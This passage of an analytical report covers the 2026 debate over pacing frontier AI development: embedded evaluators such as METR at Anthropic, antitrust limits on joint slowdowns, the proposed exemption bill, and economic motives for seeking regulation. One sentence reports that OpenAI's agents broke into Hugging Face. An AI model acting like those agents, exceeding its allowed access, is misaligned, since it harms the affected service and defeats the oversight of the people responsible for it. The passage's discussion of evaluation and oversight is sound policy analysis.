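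Critics could still fault Anthropic for making a promise in 2023 that depended on conditions it did not control. A policy that admits its limits gives the public a more accurate idea of what to expect. But it also gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back, and in a stag hunt that expectation affects whether they hold back themselves.

### The offer of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic was letting others watch it rather than slowing down, and that any slowdown still depended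 on rivals or governments.

Observation by outside evaluators can still make a later slowdown easier. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares verifying a slowdown to nuclear arms control. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the building could tell them apart. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

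Altman matched the offer the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The New Indian Express reported that the head of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Endorsing the essay is a much smaller commitment than giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which only Altman among these rivals is reported to have promised.

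The speed of Altman's reply is weaker evidence for a race to the top than it appears, because OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had already let METR investigate that incident in August. Altman also said that slowing the frontier had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei's essay may have affected the timing and form of a promise that OpenAI was already considering.

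Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet Reuters, in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, cited two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators who said that both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

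On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives these terms. The right to object matters because Anthropic later redacted much of METR's most informative evidence on automated research.

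Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic divides them into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval before they publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in that tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after it had reviewed a chapter of the company's August risk report.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect, as Anthropic admits, because banks cannot choose their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires that evaluators own no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR accepts no money from AI companies. Faculty, another planned evaluator, fits these requirements less well because it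 belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

Some protections for trade secrets could make evaluators less useful for coordination. One measure under discussion in October would have barred evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the chance of leaks, but nobody could directly compare how carefully two rivals were working. Published findings could partly make up for this if developers allowed enough detail.

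OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators when METR's staff moved into Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. By mid-October, a month after the two companies' chief executives had made similar promises, only Anthropic had turned its promise into an arrangement that outsiders could examine.

### New models after the call to slow down

The same companies continued to release more capable models. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol in late September, but then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

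None of these releases broke a promise made in September. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and none of the endorsements included a schedule. A company may have finished most of its work on a model months before release, so ten weeks is too short to judge whether anyone had slowed down. The releases do show that agreeing with the essay did not oblige a company to hold back its own model after a rival released one.

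Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on 30 November, was therefore harder for its rivals to copy than the evaluator offer. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic was also holding back new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. Google had less obvious reason to follow. Its newest model was competing with Anthropic's older ones, and in September Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google would have lost some of the time it had just gained on Anthropic if it had matched the delay.

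## Agreements between rivals and competition law

Google could have matched Anthropic's training delay on its own without breaking any law. But if the two companies had agreed to delay, they might have violated the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law. Section 1 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. A business harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses.

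### Parallel conduct and agreements

Companies act in parallel when each watches its rivals and independently decides to do the same. If a petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, neither violates section 1 unless they agreed to raise prices. Two developers can likewise each decide to test their models for longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back for as long as its rival does, and real developers could probably do that lawfully if they relied only on observing each other.

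Courts can infer an agreement, even without a signed contract, when rivals talk and then all do something that would have made no sense for any of them to do alone. Gan's estimate that a developer loses by slowing down alone could therefore help a plaintiff. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. If all three had then slowed their training at the same time, a plaintiff could have cited those talks as evidence of an agreement.

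Inviting a rival to agree can also be risky, even in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, charged the truck rental company U-Haul with inviting its competitor Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled in 2010. An essay that urges a whole industry to be careful is very different from an offer to raise prices. But a developer that publicly promised to delay its next model if a named rival did the same would be taking a legal risk.

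### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

A cartel typically restricts supply to keep prices high. If AI developers agreed to delay new models, the effect could be similar, because customers would wait longer for better models and developers could keep charging for the old ones without a rival releasing a better one.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Under the per se rule, they condemn a "naked" agreement to fix prices or limit output, without examining its effects. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables would be in a much stronger legal position.

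A good motive does little to protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would produce inferior work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that courts applying the rule of reason must consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that nobody can defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The trial court had not examined whether bidding would make engineering work more dangerous, because the answer would not have changed the result.

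The case for a joint slowdown also assumes that competition makes companies careless. Developers could try to distinguish their agreement by arguing that a delay gives customers a more reliable product, since better quality can count as a benefit to competition. That argument works much better for private safety than for public safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous answers from antitrust experts, thought the 1978 decision might prevent courts from weighing such benefits at all.

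### Why asking for a law is safer

Competitors have much more freedom when they lobby. In *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961, 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association had sued 24 railroads over a publicity campaign against trucking. The railroads had disguised their propaganda as the spontaneous opinions of others. The state's governor then vetoed a bill that would have allowed trucks to carry heavier loads, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of free speech law.

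The Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. In *Pennington* in 1965, it extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies may lobby together for a law even if they want it to hurt their competitors. LexPlug's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc* describes a narrow exception for a "sham", in which a company only pretends to seek government action.

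The doctrine protects the request for a law, but not every method of applying pressure. In the 1980s, lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this boycott was illegal, even though the lawyers were seeking legislation. By the same reasoning, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may jointly ask Congress for a waiting period before developers use new models for research, but they would be unwise to agree to stop training until Congress acts. Their calls on 30 November 2026 for strict limits were probably lawful, even if the companies coordinated them.

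Developers that want everyone to slow down therefore have a legal reason to ask for a law instead of making an agreement among themselves. A law would also bind companies such as Meta that oppose a common pace, and companies that merely obey it are not conspiring. This makes requests for regulation harder to interpret, because a developer that fears a dangerous race and one that hopes to burden its rivals would both prefer lobbying to a private agreement.

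### Forms of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Legal risk rises as rivals move from cooperating on technical dangers to cooperating on product decisions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts sharing information about threats with coordinating release dates or the pace of development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveys more forms of cooperation and the antitrust concerns they raise. The ranking below is an estimate based on those distinctions, and an agreement's details could change its place.

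| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Lowest | Companies might also exchange prices or product plans |
| Joint safety research | Low | Research partners might coordinate their products too |
| Common test standards | Moderate | Large companies might write tests that exclude rivals |
| Agreed release dates | High | Customers wait longer for better products |
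| Agreed limits on training | Highest | Companies restrict all the products that the training would have produced |

Threat sharing has the clearest precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress enacted a similar protection in 2015, but it covers traditional cybersecurity and not the newer risks from AI.

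Frontier developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, and the Forum also supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund. Neither xAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

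The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that antitrust law had limited the group's work on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to distil US models. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify such attacks, and had not discussed how to counter them. His testimony supports the developers' claim that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation, though the Forum represents the companies that would benefit from an exemption.

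Companies that formally register a joint research venture get some protection under existing law. But Just Security argues that such arrangements rarely suit researchers who have just found a flaw in a rival's model and need to warn the rival quickly.

Common standards can help customers compare models, but they can also exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit claimed that plastic conduit was dangerous and packed a meeting of a private fire safety association with new members to vote against it. The association's code influenced building rules across the country. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine did not protect the steel conduit makers. Makers of closed AI models could raise the same suspicion if they wrote a test standard so that open-weight models could not pass.

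Agreements on release dates are riskier still, even when the government would welcome the delay. A 2026 executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. A developer willing to allow 90 days might fall behind unless its rivals did the same, but an agreement among them to wait that long could look like a limit on output.

In his September essay, Amodei considered agreed limits on training, including limits on how much computing power developers use and how far they let AI improve AI. He acknowledged that some coordination would need government support, such as "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Developers don't need such a waiver to admit embedded evaluators, because each can do so without an agreement with its rivals.

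### The proposed antitrust exemption

Congress was already considering an exemption when Amodei published that essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed an earlier version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee. Latta and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

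Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill also covers a much wider range of risks, including help with biological and other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. Companies could share information and assistance to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing which risk they meant to reduce and what they planned to restrict.

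If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the listed risks. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of an action to serve other purposes. The department could seek an injunction against an illegal agreement if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if it would probably increase the risks overall.

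Writers whose organisation advised the bill's sponsors argue for it in Just Security. They say a developer gains little by limiting access to a powerful model if Chinese companies can distil a similar one from a rival's model, so the developers would have to limit access together. New guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, they say, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law.

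The safeguards leave some room for collusion. Companies would have to notify the department but not wait for its approval, and the bill would keep their notices secret from the public. The bill states that the information-sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market, but it includes no similar statement for the exemption covering agreed delays. Companies would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test to justify a delay. Whatever its purpose, a joint delay could save each developer money on computing, so a court would have to decide whether that saving was a motive or only a side effect.

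### How enforcers have responded

Antitrust officials have mostly resisted an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the combination would protect large developers from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

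The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked. That weakened the argument that antitrust law was the main obstacle to cooperation. Within three weeks, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

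Woodward also said the administration was considering extending the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to AI. Companies had less official guidance to rely on by then, because in late 2024 the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. On 17 November most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts still opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI directly, because developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe.

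No antitrust case over safety cooperation between AI developers had become public by then. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the large developers, the FTC disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but the investigation concerned disclosure and containment after incidents involving AI agents.

### An evaluator paid for by the industry

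OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed common standards and a joint oversight body. One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for the US brokerage firms that fund it. AI companies would pay for experts to evaluate high-risk models under the proposal, which 정 relayed from the *Financial Times* in September.

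Such a body could hire specialists at salaries that a government agency might struggle to match, and developers would not each choose their own evaluator. But it would also bring competitors together to decide what their products must do. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, repeated his warning about regulatory capture.

FINRA operates under a federal law and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show how that supervision can help protect an industry body from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Court allowed a suit against the exchange for making its members cut their telephone lines to an outside dealer without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had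 direct authority over them. An AI body that developers set up on their own would have no comparable protection, which would matter especially if it could keep a competitor's model off the market.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six chief executives and other senior leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is only 308 words long and describes four layers of control:

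1. The company monitors what its models can do during training and use.
2. An internal team verifies that the company's controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor examines the company.
4. A committee of the board oversees the whole process.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mostly describes what companies "should" do, and AI Central notes that it sets no deadlines or penalties and names no auditors. It also does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. AI Central objects that the companies already had such controls and had publicly demanded more. That is a fair description of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked for binding rules, but Meta and Nvidia had opposed a common pace.

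The accord carries little antitrust risk because it leaves each company free to decide what to build and when to release it. A stronger version with agreed limits on training would be legally riskier for the signatories, even if they signed it at the White House. In 1940 oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme. The accord suggests that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and the six companies could lawfully lobby for that together.

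## Why a company would ask to be regulated

Antitrust law explains why developers that want a joint slowdown would ask for a law instead of agreeing privately, but not why a company would want limits on its own business. Its leaders may believe that the public needs protection. But a company can also gain from regulation if the rules require its rivals to take the same care, raise their costs, prevent harsher regulation, make buyers trust the whole market, or spread the blame when things go wrong.

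The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. For example, a government can forbid newcomers to compete, which no company can do for itself. Stigler thought that an industry would usually prefer such protection to a subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. He noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

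He also compared truck weight limits across US states in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, so trucks threatened them less. So the limits partly reflected the interests of farmers and railways, though they also protected weak roads.

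Even ProMarket, a publication of the Chicago research centre named after Stigler, ran an essay saying he overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a more moderate view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can improve health or safety overall and still weaken competition. For example, US drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and a large company can afford the trials more easily than a small one.

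### Binding rivals to the same care

A simple model shows how a company can benefit from a rule it has to obey. Two firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output given the other's. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to produce. A firm with unit cost *c* whose rival has unit cost *r* does best by making (100 − 2*c* + *r*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of its output. With both costs at 40, each firm sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400.

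Now suppose one firm wants to spend 6 per unit on public safety, for which customers will not pay extra. If it does so alone, its profit falls to 256 and its rival's rises to 484. If a rule makes both firms spend 6, each earns 324. That is still less than the 400 each would earn if neither spent anything, but the rule cuts the drop in the first firm's profit from 144 to 76. The firm would gain more from the rule if its rival's carelessness could also harm it, as in economists' models of AI development as a race.

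This reason applies only if the company wants to be careful anyway, perhaps because its leaders fear an accident or its staff insist. The rule must also reach its serious rivals. With three identical firms in the same market, each earns 225. If a rule adds 6 to the unit costs of two of them but cannot reach the third, perhaps because it is foreign, the two regulated firms each earn 144 and the third earns 324. A company that wants to bind its rivals should therefore care a great deal about inspections and foreign competitors.

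### Raising rivals' costs

A company may also want a rule because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the company. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why this can work better than a price war. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money now in the hope of higher profits later. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival produces less, and the company can immediately charge more or sell more, even if the rival stays in the market. For example, a compulsory product standard might exclude some competitors while costing the largest firm almost nothing.

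In the two-firm model, if a rule adds 2 to the first firm's unit cost and 10 to its rival's, the first firm's profit rises from 400 to 484 and the rival's falls to 196.

| Case | First firm's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| First firm alone spends 6 on safety | 256 | 484 | 62 |
| Rule adds 6 to both firms' costs | 324 | 324 | 64 |
| Rule adds 2 to the first firm's cost and 10 to its rival's | 484 | 196 | 64 |

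The first firm gains only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own, because the formula for output subtracts a firm's own cost twice and adds its rival's cost once. Both rules in the table raise the price to 64, so a customer could not tell from the price whether a rule was even-handed or favoured one firm.

The condition is easier to meet when a rule burdens many rivals. One of five identical firms gains if the rule raises each competitor's cost by more than 1.25 times the increase in its own. Salop and Scheffman model one large firm among many small ones, and also find that the large firm gains more when customers have few alternatives. In an industry that newcomers can't easily enter, even a rule that burdens every firm equally can sometimes raise profits, because prices may rise by more than average costs.

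The table also shows why motives are hard to separate. A firm that already spends 6 on safety pays nothing more when a rule requires everyone to spend the same. Its profit rises from 256 to 324, while its rival's falls from 484 to 324. An observer who looked only at who gained would conclude that the firm was attacking its rival, even though it had been giving up profit for safety before the rule existed.

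Innes and Sam (2008) include the hope of bringing about regulation among the possible motives for companies that voluntarily reduce pollution. But if the firm in the model took those precautions in order to bring about the rule, it would end up with 324 instead of the 400 it earned when neither firm took precautions. The strategy pays only if the safety measure costs the firm less than half of what it costs its rival.

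### Compliance costs and small companies

Some costs of regulation do not depend on how much a company sells. A company may need lawyers, auditors and a reporting system whatever its size. If these cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 25% for one with $20 million.

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that early theories of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. In a two-firm model, fixed costs, by contrast, don't change either firm's most profitable output, so as long as both stay in business, each firm's profit falls by the amount of the cost. The larger firm gains only if the cost drives the smaller one out or keeps a newcomer from entering.

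Suppose the rival's unit cost is 60 while the first firm's is still 40. The first firm earns about 711 and its rival about 44. If a rule costs each of them a fixed 50, the rival would lose money, so it closes. The first firm then has the market to itself and earns 850 after paying for compliance, while customers pay 70 instead of about 67. Conversable Economist describes the same pressure in US banking, where the costs of complying with the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the industry.

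Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. If the $5 million rule applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the company with $20 million pays nothing. A company just over that threshold pays about 1% of its revenue. That is a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company pays, but it is unlikely to ruin the smaller company. The start-up may even gain, because its larger competitors have a cost that it does not.

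The rule then burdens a large rival, either one that has recently crossed the threshold or a frontier developer that would have to change its practices more than the company asking for the rule. A developer that already admits outside evaluators, for example, would have less to change under a law that required them. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if the law made it harder to release the open-weight models they build on. A revenue threshold also leaves a safety gap, because a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a dangerous model and remain exempt.

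Legislators may insist on protecting small AI companies whatever the large ones ask for, so a large company's support for such an exemption doesn't prove that it is being generous. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

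### Heading off a worse rule

A company that expects regulation may try to get a milder version first. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game in three stages. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay for a campaign for a stricter law, which the firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

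Voluntary cuts can persuade consumers that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. This works only when organising is neither too hard nor too easy. If consumers could never organise a campaign, firms have no reason to make concessions. If organising took almost no effort, firms would have to concede so much that they would rather fight. Voluntary cuts can prevent campaigns in a wider range of cases if firms coordinate them, though this may require care with antitrust law.

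Maxwell and colleagues also examined US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although the government did not regulate them. They used membership in conservation groups to measure how likely a state was to adopt stricter rules. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of people were members, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution had led people to join. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves when they fear regulation, but the evidence concerns voluntary cuts, not requests for regulation, and the researchers assume in their model that firms always lobby for weaker rules.

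A company might ask for a mild law because it can calm the public, as voluntary restraint can. Unlike voluntary restraint, a national law may also override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. A company that faces fifty different sets of rules could save money under one national standard, even a fairly strict one. Asking for a milder law only helps, however, if the threat of harsher laws is real and the milder law blocks them. If it doesn't block them, the company will have to obey both.

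The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes that some AI companies ask for regulation because they expect costlier rules if they stay out of the debate. It considers pressure from competitors a more important motive. The institute prefers private standards to most AI regulation, so it has a reason to emphasise selfish motives.

### Trust and shared blame

Regulation can also increase demand. Buyers who cannot judge safety themselves may trust an official inspection more than a seller's promises. In the two-firm model, suppose a rule adds 6 to each firm's unit cost but makes customers willing to pay 10 more per unit. Each firm's profit then rises from 400 to about 455. In this model, both firms gain whenever the rule raises the amount customers will pay per unit by more than it raises the unit cost.

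Companies with the worst safety reputations may gain the most from government certification. If it convinced buyers that all frontier developers were equally safe, a developer known for caution would lose part of what set it apart. That developer might prefer published test results, which show differences between companies, to a pass-or-fail certificate. A rule that protects only people other than a company's customers will probably add little to what those customers will pay.

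A company that expects lawsuits has another reason to want rules, because it can tell a jury that it followed them. US courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, not a complete defence, but a federal statute can block some claims entirely. Congress began requiring health warnings on cigarette packets in the 1960s, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal law on those warnings blocked some claims that manufacturers had failed to warn smokers. A company with this motive should want detailed rules or official approval for each product. If a government agency approves a model that later causes a disaster, the public will blame the agency as well as the developer.

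### Bootleggers, Baptists and sincere concern

Companies that profit from a rule often have allies who want it for moral reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described joining a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would get rid of them.

He explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol while the legal shops are closed. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers, who stay out of sight, help pay for the politics.

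In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle advised looking at a law's details to find the bootleggers. The Baptists might be satisfied with a ban on drinking on Sundays, but the bootleggers want a ban on selling. His example was the 1977 US air pollution rules, which required all new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if the plants burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly approved. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

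A company's researchers may fear a catastrophe while its lobbyists see a commercial opportunity, so the company's concern can be sincere even when it would profit from the rule it supports. The clearest evidence of sincerity would be support for a rule that cost the company more than its rivals, or continued support for a rule that no longer benefited it.

| Explanation | Rule the company should ask for | What would count against the explanation |
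|---|---|---|
| Binding rivals to the same care | Equal duties for all serious rivals, with inspections | The company does not practise the care it wants to require |
| Raising rivals' costs | Duties that it already meets or that others cannot afford | The rule costs it more than its rivals |
| Heading off a worse rule | A mild national law that overrides stricter ones | It keeps asking after the threat has passed |
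| Making buyers trust the market | Visible standards, tests or labels | Buyers would not notice the rule |
| Sharing blame or liability | Detailed instructions, official approval, limits on lawsuits | It accepts full liability as well |
| Public interest | Whatever reduces harm most | It fights the parts that would cost it most |

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In June 2009 President Obama signed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, had lobbied for the law, while its main competitors opposed it. *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009) reported that the company had about 51% of the US market and its nearest rival, Reynolds American, about 28%.

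The law restricted advertising and required FDA approval for new products, both of which make it harder for competitors to take customers from a market leader. A Reynolds spokeswoman told Higgins that when companies can say less to customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place". Philip Morris denied it would gain an advantage and said all manufacturers would have to meet the same high standards. Most smaller cigarette makers took Reynolds's side, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*.

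The industry also had to pay for the new regulator through fees. The Associated Press' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill* put them at up to $235 million in 2010 and $712 million in 2019. The law divided the fees by market share, so they did not favour Philip Morris. Any advantage to the company came from the limits on advertising and new products.

Company records suggest other motives as well. Philip Morris strongly opposed FDA regulation until 1997. The tobacco industry critic Anne Landman describes a confidential 1998 memo in which a Philip Morris lawyer recommended supporting regulation to preserve the status quo. According to *Regulatory Strategy Project* on the wiki SourceWatch, by 1999 the company had listed what it would and would not accept, and it wanted to prevent the FDA from requiring changes that would make cigarettes unpalatable. The company seems to have been trying to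 head off harsher rules. But the Supreme Court removed the most immediate threat in 2000, when it ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and Philip Morris kept lobbying for regulation until 2009.

Philip Morris's interest in public trust helps to explain that persistence. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reported that, in the company's own market research, 63% of people thought FDA regulation would lead the public to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Liability is a weaker explanation, since the law didn't protect manufacturers from lawsuits, although a better image might still have helped the company with juries. Public interest explains little, because a company mainly concerned about health would not have tried so hard to keep its cigarettes pleasant to smoke.

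The law still had supporters in public health. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Higgins that it might strengthen Philip Morris, but said the goal was to shrink the whole market. Ten years later, Philip Morris still sold about half of US cigarettes, and the share of American adults who smoked had fallen from about 21% to 14%. These figures are weak evidence of the law's effect, since market leaders often stay ahead and smoking had been falling for decades. But the company and the campaigners could both have been right to support it.

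### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed they were harmful, but for the next decade it resisted most new limits. In September 1986 it announced it would support an international limit. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century.

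DuPont had several commercial reasons to change its position. The US had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while many European countries had not. American producers feared that the US would again act alone, whereas a treaty would also bind their European competitors. DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. The US government then gave the rights to produce the remaining CFCs to existing manufacturers, in proportion to their output in 1986. This is the kind of protection from newcomers that Stigler had described. In 1989 Congress taxed CFCs, partly to recover the resulting profits.

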